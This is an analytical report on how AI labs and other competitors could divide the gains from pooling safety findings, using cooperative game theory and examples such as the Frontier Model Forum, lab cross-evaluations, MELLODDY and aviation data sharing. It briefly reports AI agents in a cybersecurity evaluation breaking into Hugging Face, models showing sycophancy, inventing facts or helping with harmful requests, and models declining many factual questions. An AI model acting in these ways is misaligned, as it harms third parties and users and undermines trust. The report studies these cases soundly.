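The stability result changes if each unit can use the shared model for its own patients, as real hospitals would. The value of the full pool is then 3 × 24 = 72. Free sharing gives each unit 24, and no group gains by leaving, although cardiology would lose only one patient. With payments between the units, e* is −5.5, so every group would lose at least 5.5 by leaving. The two cases use the same trained models and scores, and differ only in who is assumed to benefit.

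The starting point of the scale also matters. Suppose the three units share one profit, but only for patients beyond the 14 that the age and sex unit can identify. All seven values fall by 14, leaving 10 to divide. The least core now gives cardiology 7.5, or 75 per cent of the total, up from 54 per cent, and e* falls from 10 to 1.5. Labs that stood to gain from one scale or the other would have good reason to argue over it.

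Recall also ignores false alarms, so any unit could raise its separate value to 28 by labelling every patient ill. The F1 score in the intrusion example avoids this problem, but neither score measures safety. The benefit of a red-team finding is the harm that a fix prevents, and a test set of past cases cannot measure that harm.

*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) offers a better design for such tests, though for a different payment rule. Four simulated participants train image classifiers in all 15 possible groups, with five random seeds. For each seed, every group trains five times to supply the values for the payment rule and another 20 times as a separate benchmark, for a total of 1,875 runs. The researchers fixed the protocol in advance and kept all five seeds, including those for which the design had no feasible solution. They also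 measured how much sampling error could change the results. Six labs would need 1,575 runs to measure each of their 63 groups 25 times.

### Cutting 65,534 trainings to 97

To test a larger federation, Ni and colleagues divided each of the four organisations in the intrusion example into four equal parts. The resulting 16 participants form 65,534 groups smaller than the full federation, too many to train a model for each. Their method builds up a group one participant at a time and stops adding to it in two cases:

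- The newest participant raises the score by less than a threshold t₁.
- The group's score is within a threshold t₂ of the full federation's.

The method then removes the newest participant and tries another. The linear program uses only the groups that the method has evaluated. The method needed 97 trainings with both thresholds at 0.1 and 71 with both at 0.15. Ni and colleagues did not compare the resulting payoffs with the exact solution for 16 participants, which they believe would take too much computation.

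Sixteen participants form 16 groups of one and 120 pairs, so with 97 trainings the method skipped at least 39 of these 136 smallest groups. The thresholds are also large compared with the payoffs. The full federation is worth at most 1, so the average participant receives at most 0.0625. With a threshold of 0.1, the method can therefore treat a contribution larger than the average payoff as negligible.

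A skipped group can still have a reason to leave. Suppose that no share is negative and no group scores higher than the full federation. If A and B together score within 0.1 of the full federation, adding C can raise their score by at most 0.1 and cannot lower their combined payoff, so the excess of A, B and C is at most 0.1 above that of A and B. A similar limit holds for a participant that the method skips because it adds too little, if contributions shrink as groups grow. But the possible error increases by another 0.1 for each such participant in the group.

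The method can fail badly when a lab's contribution grows with the size of the group it joins. Suppose four labs pool incident reports, and a pattern becomes visible only when A, B and C compare theirs. Those three can earn 80 together, all four can earn 100, and every other group earns nothing. Adding a second lab to a first adds no value, so the method stops at pairs and never evaluates A, B and C together. Every smaller group it has evaluated is worth zero, so it gives each lab 25. A, B and C receive 75 in total and would gain 5 by leaving D out. A division of 30, 30, 30 and 10 would have kept all four together, because any group that left would lose at least 10.

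Ni and colleagues recommend thresholds close to zero for high-stakes uses with two to five participants. A consortium of six labs is barely larger, so it has little reason to skip any group.

### What impartial observers consider fair

Even a correctly computed division has to be acceptable to the people who sign the contract. Yan and Procaccia cite a 1988 study by Williams, *An empirical test of cooperative game solution concepts*, as evidence that the core predicts how people divide payments in markets, while the Shapley value has less empirical support. Later experiments offer less support for the core.

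*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2022) reports an experiment in which people with no stake in the result divided money among three others. They saw what each group of recipients could earn and decided how to split what all three could earn together. These amounts depended on the recipients' quiz results in one version and were random in another. At the end of each session in these two versions, one randomly chosen decision set the recipients' real payments. In a third version, the decisions were about imaginary musicians.

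The average choice was a mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value. In the 2020 working paper, the weight on the Shapley value was about 37 per cent when the recipients had taken the quiz, similar when the amounts were random, and roughly 55 per cent for the musicians. In the quiz version, this mixture described 93 per cent of decision makers better than either the nucleolus or another established rule did. The observers also gave money to recipients who added nothing to any group.

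The working paper's opening example shows how such a mixture would affect stability. Three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 can earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 can earn $600, and 2 and 3 can earn $400. Nobody can earn anything alone. The core contains exactly one division of the $900, so e* is zero.

| Rule | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 | Gain to 1 and 2 from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
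| Equal split | $300 | $300 | $300 | $200 |
| Mixture with 55 per cent Shapley value | $355 | $300 | $245 | $145 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Least core | $500 | $300 | $100 | $0 |

If an outside arbitrator chose the allocation these observers consider fair, the first two musicians would have a reason to drop the third. But a consortium that adopted the least core would have to justify paying one member $500 and another $100 for the same concert.

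### How people bargain

Bargainers are also drawn to equal splits, even though they, unlike the observers, have something to gain. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, gave groups of three people five minutes to reach an agreement by text chat. One player was essential to earning anything, the other two were interchangeable, and all three together earned more than any pair. The experiment varied how much the essential player could earn with only one partner.

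Suppose all three players can earn 100 together and the essential player can earn 90 with either partner. The least core then gives the essential player 90 and the others 5 each. If the essential player and a partner can earn only 30, the least core gives everyone a third, because the constraints on single players are then tighter than those on pairs. The nucleolus is the only least-core division in these games. It therefore predicts that the essential player's power matters only when a pair can earn enough to make leaving out the third player a serious threat.

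Lu and Stancsics found this pattern, but with much smaller differences between the players. A large fraction of the agreements were equal splits, and many messages appealed to fairness. In a separate version, a player who added nothing to any group still received a fifth of the total on average. Essential players received high payoffs only when they excluded one of the others.

The agreements also often violated the core's stability condition. People sometimes accepted a division even though two of them could have earned more as a pair. A positive excess therefore does not mean that a group will leave, so the least core is a poor predictor of both payoffs and departures in these games, although it does show which groups have an incentive to leave.

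In a similar 1977 experiment by Murnighan and Roth, the essential player had even more power because adding the third person earned nothing extra. The core gives that player everything, while the Shapley value gives them two-thirds. According to Lu and Stancsics, the results were close to the Shapley value, and the essential player received less when the players could communicate more.

Repeated bargaining adds the possibility of retaliation. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, proposed modeling cooperation as a player's decision to accept another player as their agent. He later tested the idea with Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012). Groups of three played 40 rounds. In each round, the procedure selected one player to divide the group's profit, including that player's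 own share. De Clippel and Rozen report that the more aggressive one player's demands were, the more aggressive the others' became. A lab that insisted on its full least-core payment every year might provoke the same response.

If labs A, B and C were drawn to equal splits, this would do little harm in the shared-access game without sharing costs, where an equal split is the same as free sharing. But when the sharing cost k is 45, the pool depends on a payment to A, which negotiators might refuse to make if they saw equal treatment as the only fair outcome.

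Companies may also bargain differently from people in a laboratory. A manager who accepts less than the company could earn elsewhere has to justify that to the company's owners, and the company can spend months negotiating with the help of lawyers. Both should make equal splits less attractive to companies than to strangers with five minutes to agree. But the same few developers deal with each other for years and may value a reputation for fairness. The experiment could not measure the effect of reputation because roles changed every round.

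### Who gets left out

The grand coalition does not always form, and people do not reliably find the groups that the theory predicts. Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, tested this with glove games, in which a left or right glove has value only as part of a pair. The groups that formed in the 62 games matched a core outcome about 42 per cent of the time.

In experiments in a laboratory and on two online platforms, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) found that coalitions often exclude the player with the most resources (*Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*). Strong players demand a larger share, and weaker players expect this, so they approach each other first. The experiments in *Too Big to Prevail* confirm a related prediction, that a player can lose out by being too strong when members can renegotiate the split after forming a coalition.

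The least core recommends larger payments to labs with better outside options, but in these experiments, claims of that kind made strong players unattractive partners. In the shared-access game, B and C would lose A's 30 unique findings if they excluded it, so they have good reason to pay. But they might worry that A would demand more once they depended on its data. A contract that fixed the payment formula for several years would reduce that risk but make it harder to adjust payments as the labs' libraries changed.

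Requiring too much of members can also keep people from joining. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* studies groups that pay for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. In these experiments, only a few players joined when the rules required members to take full account of the benefits to each other. Safety research is partly a public good, since non-members also benefit when a consortium prevents an accident. A lab that expects to benefit anyway has less reason to join, and a least-core division among the members does not change that.

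## What frontier developers share now

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum share safety findings with each other, apparently without payment. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and outside evaluators now work inside both companies. A larger body that would set standards for testing and incident reports is still a plan.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The agreement of March 2025 is voluntary and covers three categories of information, for which the Frontier Model Forum gives these examples.

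| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, deliberately corrupted training data |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, to cyberattacks, or to models acting autonomously |

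Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information ranging from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum used this information to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum and to distribute some tools too sensitive to publish.

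The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses for information that members receive. For example, a lab may use a competitor's finding to improve its safeguards or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. Limits like these should reduce r, the loss a lab suffers when its rivals learn more, because a rival is not allowed to use the finding to make its models more capable in general. Some rivalry would remain, since a lab that fixes a flaw also has a better product to sell. The brief does not describe a way to check how recipients use what they learn.

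The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. In the three-lab model, penalties and liability are part of the sharing cost k, while competitive disadvantage is r. The Forum does not estimate any of them. It calls for clearer legal protection. It says its own legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but describes them only in general terms.

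It also argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, by which it means formal notice to a government body. If joining a sharing forum exposed companies to reporting duties, the Forum expects they would "rationally limit what they share". Sharing of near misses and early warnings would decline most, because many of them don't meet the threshold for a formal report and reach other labs only if someone volunteers them.

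The Forum does not mention a payment, a system of credit or a minimum contribution in any of its accounts of the agreement. A confidential rule could exist, but the Forum describes free sharing. The three-lab example shows that a pool can be stable without payments, so their absence does not mean the Forum's pool is about to break up. But if k rose, the members would have no agreed way to pay the largest contributor to stay.

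The Forum has not published how many findings the members exchanged, who supplied them, or how many of them other members already had. It reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms but does not describe any of them or measure their effect. Estimating a coalition's value would require this information.

The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a framework for jailbreaks that could make the findings easier to count, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. If the final version helped members agree on when two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw, and how serious the flaw is, it would reduce the grading errors that make estimated values unreliable.

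### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In August, each published a report titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access to its models and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

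OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, without web access, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which kept them from giving many wrong answers but also made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions but also invented more facts.

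Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they were too willing to help with harmful requests in simulated settings. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

This exchange resembles the one-for-one swaps in Yang and Kandasamy's model more than a pool with a dividend. Each side gave access and testing effort and received the other's results, so neither needed a formula to work out what it was owed. The tests were useful partly because they differed. A company that has trained its model against its own tests can learn something new from a competitor's, even if both are equally good at testing.

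OpenAI and Anthropic published their results, so other developers could read about the weaknesses without testing anything and lost little by being outside the exchange. The two companies each kept a smaller private benefit, detailed knowledge of how their own models had failed.

Developers can easily withdraw access to their models. Wired reported on 1 August 2025, shortly before the two reports came out, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which ban using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies therefore kept safety testing separate from a commercial dispute, though either could have ended the testing at any time.

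### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an American body to test the most advanced models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

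Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If the tests revealed major risks, the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares his proposed agency, which could block releases from its first day, to the Federal Aviation Administration.

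Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

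The fullest public summary of the plan comes from 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do four things:

- support tests by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- define how labs should carry out the safety commitments they have already made
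- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre already does some of this work, but part of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The centre's independence is another concern. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This might make a lab that worries about regulatory penalties, a kind of fear the Forum warns about, more reluctant to give the centre an embarrassing finding.

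Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, so its founding members could influence who the other players are. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to competitors. 李 also quotes a skeptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public concern.

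No launch had become public by early December 2026, and the published reports don't specify how the founders would divide the costs. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry and wanted enough to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale computing. The least core would be a natural way to divide these costs, since they are monetary and each founder could compare its share with the cost of testing alone or with one partner.

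Shared computing would also give a lab more to lose by leaving. A lab that leaves keeps every jailbreak it has read but loses access to the Authority's computers. If large customers insisted on models that had passed the Authority's certification tests, a lab that left would also lose sales for as long as it stayed out.

US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that leaves gives up much of its business. A body that three AI companies set up on their own would have no such power over them, so the comparison with FINRA is misleading on this point. The reports do not describe any penalty for leaving, and Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined.

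### Evaluators inside the labs

The Authority would accredit auditors, but some evaluators have already begun working inside labs. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

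OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* uses internal data to estimate how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but had to trust its judgment for much of the reasoning.

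That case concerned the pace of research, which is commercially more sensitive than most safety findings. A pool would face a milder version of the same conflict, because the details that let another lab reproduce an attack can also reveal how the affected model works. An evaluator could confirm how many of a lab's findings are real and how serious they are without passing on the details, and the consortium could base payments on the confirmed numbers. But members would still need the details to fix their own models, so certification couldn't replace sharing them.

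METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to learn how far their findings overlap, which neither company knows. From the overlap and the size of each company's library of findings, it could calculate how many distinct findings the two hold together. Neither company has announced that it permits such a comparison, and an evaluator that passed information between clients without permission would probably lose access to both.

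More auditors are due soon under a voluntary accord that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess those controls, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

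According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aimed to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each auditor would examine one company at a time, so the accord does not provide for pooling findings.

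Congress may require developers to share more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Inspections of every developer, like compulsory incident reports, would add nothing to k.

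### Lawsuits over incidents

Labs deciding whether to disclose an incident have a recent example of one that led to a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

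The lawsuit shows that an incident can be expensive, but only the expected cost that disclosure adds belongs in k. Suppose a lawsuit over an incident would cost a lab the equivalent of 100 findings. If the chance of a lawsuit is 30 per cent when the lab keeps quiet and 40 per cent when it tells the pool, disclosure adds 10 to k. The other 30 is an expected cost of the incident itself, which the lab bears whether or not it joins the consortium.

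Telling competitors about an attack on another company may add little legal risk, because the victim can discover and report the attack anyway. The added risk is greatest for incidents that nobody outside the lab would otherwise learn about. Without disclosure, the chance of a lawsuit over such an incident may be close to zero, so almost all of the legal risk counts towards k. Consortium members might therefore readily discuss incidents already in the news but say little about others.

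The SAFE AI Act could increase this risk. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Clearer liability would give labs a stronger reason to prevent incidents, and so to learn from each other's, but without some protection for shared reports, it would also encourage them to keep their own secret.

### Antitrust law and the "cartel" charge

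Working with competitors carries legal risks. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The complaint is about how fast the companies develop their products, so it does not directly challenge an exchange of jailbreaks. It is more relevant to the part of Hassabis's proposal under which a standards body could coordinate a slowdown. The Forum's agreement looks less open to such a challenge because it has narrow categories and limits on use.

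A few days before the lawsuit, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and who would be allowed to take part. His objection is harder to dismiss because the planned Authority's membership is uncertain. In the model that treats labs as rivals, the members with the most findings can gain by excluding a weaker one, and Cohere would be the weaker one.

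The labs disagree about whether they need legal protection. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for a waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts the same question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

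Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Claims Journal article. The article described the chance of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

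The exemption, as described there, is for sharing information. It is unclear whether it would also protect a formula for payments between competitors, which might attract more attention from regulators than free sharing does. To calculate least-core payments, the labs would have to tell each other or a third party what they could earn in various partnerships. Having an independent administrator do the calculation, and measuring value in safety findings instead of revenue, should reduce the risk.

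Antitrust law could also make a pool more stable if it penalised exclusion. Suppose r = 0.4 and labs A, B and C share without payments. A and B would each get 64 by excluding C and 60 by including it, so an expected legal cost of more than 4 each would remove their reason to exclude it. At r = 0.7, no division is stable, even with payments. But if any pair that excluded the third lab faced a joint legal cost of 9, a payment of 20 from C to A would be just enough to keep all three in the pool, leaving A with 50, B with 30 and C with 10.

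The legal risk has to fall only on exclusive groups. If members of every pool faced the same risk, the full consortium would bear it too, and it would work like k. Regulators could make this distinction by publishing guidance that treats open safety pools more leniently than closed ones.

### Who could leave, and what they would lose

The arrangements differ in what a departing company would give up.

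| Arrangement | Players | What a company loses by leaving | What the others can withdraw | Coalition values measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Future findings and shared tools | New findings, but not those it has read | None published |
| Cross-evaluation | OpenAI and Anthropic | The other company's next tests | Access to models, but not past results | Test results for the pair, with no overall value |
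| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first; others undecided | Unknown, possibly certification and testing compute | Certification and compute | None |
| Embedded evaluators | One lab and its evaluators | Credibility with outsiders | Nothing from other labs, because none contribute | None |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Political goodwill | Nothing, because the companies pool nothing | None |

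Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the accord's six companies, while Nvidia and SpaceX are in the accord but not the Forum. A consortium of all eight would have 254 proper, nonempty coalitions, about four times as many as the Forum's 62.

The three companies planning the Authority are one of those 62 coalitions, and OpenAI and Anthropic are another. All three companies remain in the Forum, so these projects are not defections, and they don't show what the smaller groups would be worth on their own. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, for example, they were also learning from four other members.

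The Forum could estimate many of the missing values without asking anyone to leave. Each time a member shared a finding, the others could record whether they already had it. The number of distinct findings a group would hold on its own is the total minus those that only members outside the group had. In the three-lab example, 10 of the 100 findings are known only to C, so A and B together hold 90. The Forum could use this one log to calculate the counts for all 63 nonempty groups of its members.

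Members could gain by falsifying the log. Suppose C falsely claims that it already had 10 of the 30 findings that only A holds. In the shared-access game without rivalry, C would then pay 13 1/3 under the least core instead of 20. A would receive only 6 2/3, and B would receive the other 6 2/3 without having done anything. Depositing cryptographic fingerprints of the libraries in advance would prevent such false claims for exact copies.

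The log would also count findings without measuring how much harm they prevent. The Forum could ask members to record which findings led them to change a model or a safeguard, and give those findings more weight. These records would replace the Forum's general statement about improvements at member firms with figures for calculating payments, but members would again have a reason to understate how much they had learned.

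## How earlier data pools among competitors held together

Competitors in drug discovery, aviation and cybersecurity have pooled sensitive data for years. None of the three pools examined here is known to have divided its benefits by the core, the least core or the Shapley value. Most members received similar access regardless of what they supplied, and public money covered a large part of the cost.

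### MELLODDY: ten drug companies, one shared model

From June 2019 to May 2022, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, Janssen and Novartis, trained models together in a project called MELLODDY. The models predict from a molecule's structure whether it will have a useful or toxic effect. The project's main paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 assays (laboratory tests of what a compound does). Most of the data played a supporting role, and about 100 million measurements served the main prediction tasks, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022).

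The companies did not show each other their compounds. Each model had a common trunk, which learned a general description of molecules, and a private head, which predicted the results of one company's assays. After each training step, every company hid its proposed changes to the trunk with random numbers and sent them to a central server. The random numbers cancelled out when the server added all ten contributions, and the companies received the sum. The heads stayed with the companies that owned them.

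All ten companies got better models. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4 per cent in classifying molecules as active or inactive, 2 per cent in estimating the strength of an effect, and 10 per cent in the range of molecules for which a model could make confident predictions. These percentages measure how far the shared model closed the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, calls the improvements modest and reports that companies' own classifiers already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. A gain of 4 per cent would raise a score of 0.7 to 0.712.

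The gains varied a good deal between companies. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former member of the project leader's team, puts the largest gains at 12.5 per cent for classification and 4.8 per cent for estimating strength. MELLODDY's *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, a set of slides on the second yearly run, gives an average gain of 1.63 per cent on assays of how the body absorbs and processes a drug, with a standard deviation of 0.013. If the standard deviation is a fraction, it equals 1.3 percentage points, so some companies probably gained very little. The project anonymised the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that brought the most data gained the least.

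The budget was €18.4 million. The drug companies contributed €10 million and the chipmaker Nvidia €120,000, according to World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reports that the rest, about 45 per cent, came from the European Union through its Innovative Medicines Initiative. The ten drug companies therefore paid an average of €1 million each for three years of access to a model trained on data from all of them.

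### Why MELLODDY did not score contributions

Oldenhof and colleagues call the Shapley value the "silver bullet" for scoring each partner's contribution but say that computing it is infeasible in many real cases. They add that it matters most when partners sell the shared model and have to divide the proceeds. MELLODDY's partners kept their improved models for their own use, so they had no joint income to divide.

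Cost alone would not have ruled out an exact calculation. Ten companies form 1,023 nonempty groups. In its third year, the project spent $1.189 million on computing for 219 training and evaluation plans, or about $5,400 each. At that price, one plan for every group would have cost about $5.6 million, and probably less because all but one group would have had fewer than ten companies.

Privacy was the harder obstacle. An attacker who could see one company's update to the trunk could tell with over 90 per cent accuracy whether that company's data included a given compound. Summing the updates hid which company had the compound, but only while the same companies took part in every step. If one left, any compound that showed up only before its departure must have been its own. The secrecy that made the companies willing to join also hid the numbers needed to divide payoffs by contribution. The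 Shapley value and the least core both require training a model with and without each company, which would also expose which company had a compound unless the companies saw only the scores, not the models.

Leaving was also awkward because all ten companies had to stay connected throughout training. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups. Such a rule would stop a single company from leaving but allow the joint departures that the core is meant to prevent.

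MELLODDY ended on schedule, and the companies planned to use the models in their own research. The project had meant to offer its platform to others as a paid service, a goal also set out in the EU's project record, CORDIS's *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery*. The ten companies do not appear to have trained another model together. Newer arrangements have different members and terms. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes FAITE, a five-company pilot for antibody drugs, and Eli Lilly's TuneLab, in which other companies use Lilly's models and in return let Lilly train those models on their data. TuneLab comes closest to stating explicitly what a company must give for access, but Lilly sets the terms, and users do not negotiate as a coalition over a common surplus.

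### Aviation: what the airlines submit

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. Airlines submit confidential data, mainly aircraft recordings from routine flights and employee reports of safety problems, including the employees' own mistakes. By January 2013 the system held over 136,000 employee reports and data from more than 9 million flights, according to an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013).

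Airlines remove crew and company names before sending their data to MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. A board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives must approve every analysis. An airline can compare its own record with the average for similar airlines but cannot look up a competitor's record. Small operators join mainly for the pooled results, because they have too few flights to spot rare hazards on their own.

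Membership has grown for most of the programme's life.

| Date | Airlines | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 or 11, depending on the source | None reported |
| January 2013 | 44 | A few business operators and flight schools |
| August 2015 | 45 | 15 business operators |
| About 2018 | 47 | 88 business operators, 12 universities |
| September 2020 | 41 | Not reported |
| Latest total | More than 220 operators of all kinds | |

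ASIAS's own history gives the first count of seven and the latest total. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) gives the 2015 figures, *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* (Mark) gives those for about 2018, and a second audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) gives those for 2020.

Total membership grew, but only six of the 11 airlines that belonged in 2007 were still members in 2013. The auditors mention mergers as one reason a carrier might stop being listed, and coverage figures suggest that mergers explain most of the change. Members accounted for 95 per cent of scheduled and other large-aircraft airline operations in 2013 and 99 per cent by 2020, so any airlines that had left and kept flying must have been small.

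Not every member supplied every type of data. In 2013, 39 of the 44 airlines submitted pilots' reports, but only 24 submitted flight recordings, 19 submitted mechanics' reports and four submitted cabin crews' reports. Flight recordings covered about 41 per cent of operations. Many of these gaps had innocent causes: some older aircraft lacked the equipment, and one airline captured only 60 to 75 per cent of its flight data because it had too few staff to download them. In rare cases, an airline ran a reporting programme but did not share the results. MITRE warned that voluntary reports are biased and seldom describe high-risk events.

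### Legal protection and the withdrawals of 2006 to 2010

FAA inspectors cannot use the confidential data in ASIAS to oversee airlines, although 74 per cent of surveyed inspectors and analysts who knew of the system said that national trends would improve their work. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2013) that the secrecy was needed to get airlines to hand over information. The 2021 audit found that inspectors still had no access to the national trends.

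The FAA added to this protection in October 2026, when it finalised an order that generally exempts safety information from public-records requests if companies share it voluntarily through the US Aviation Safety Team, the partnership that ASIAS joined in 2024. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse. The FAA may still publish anonymised or aggregated findings.

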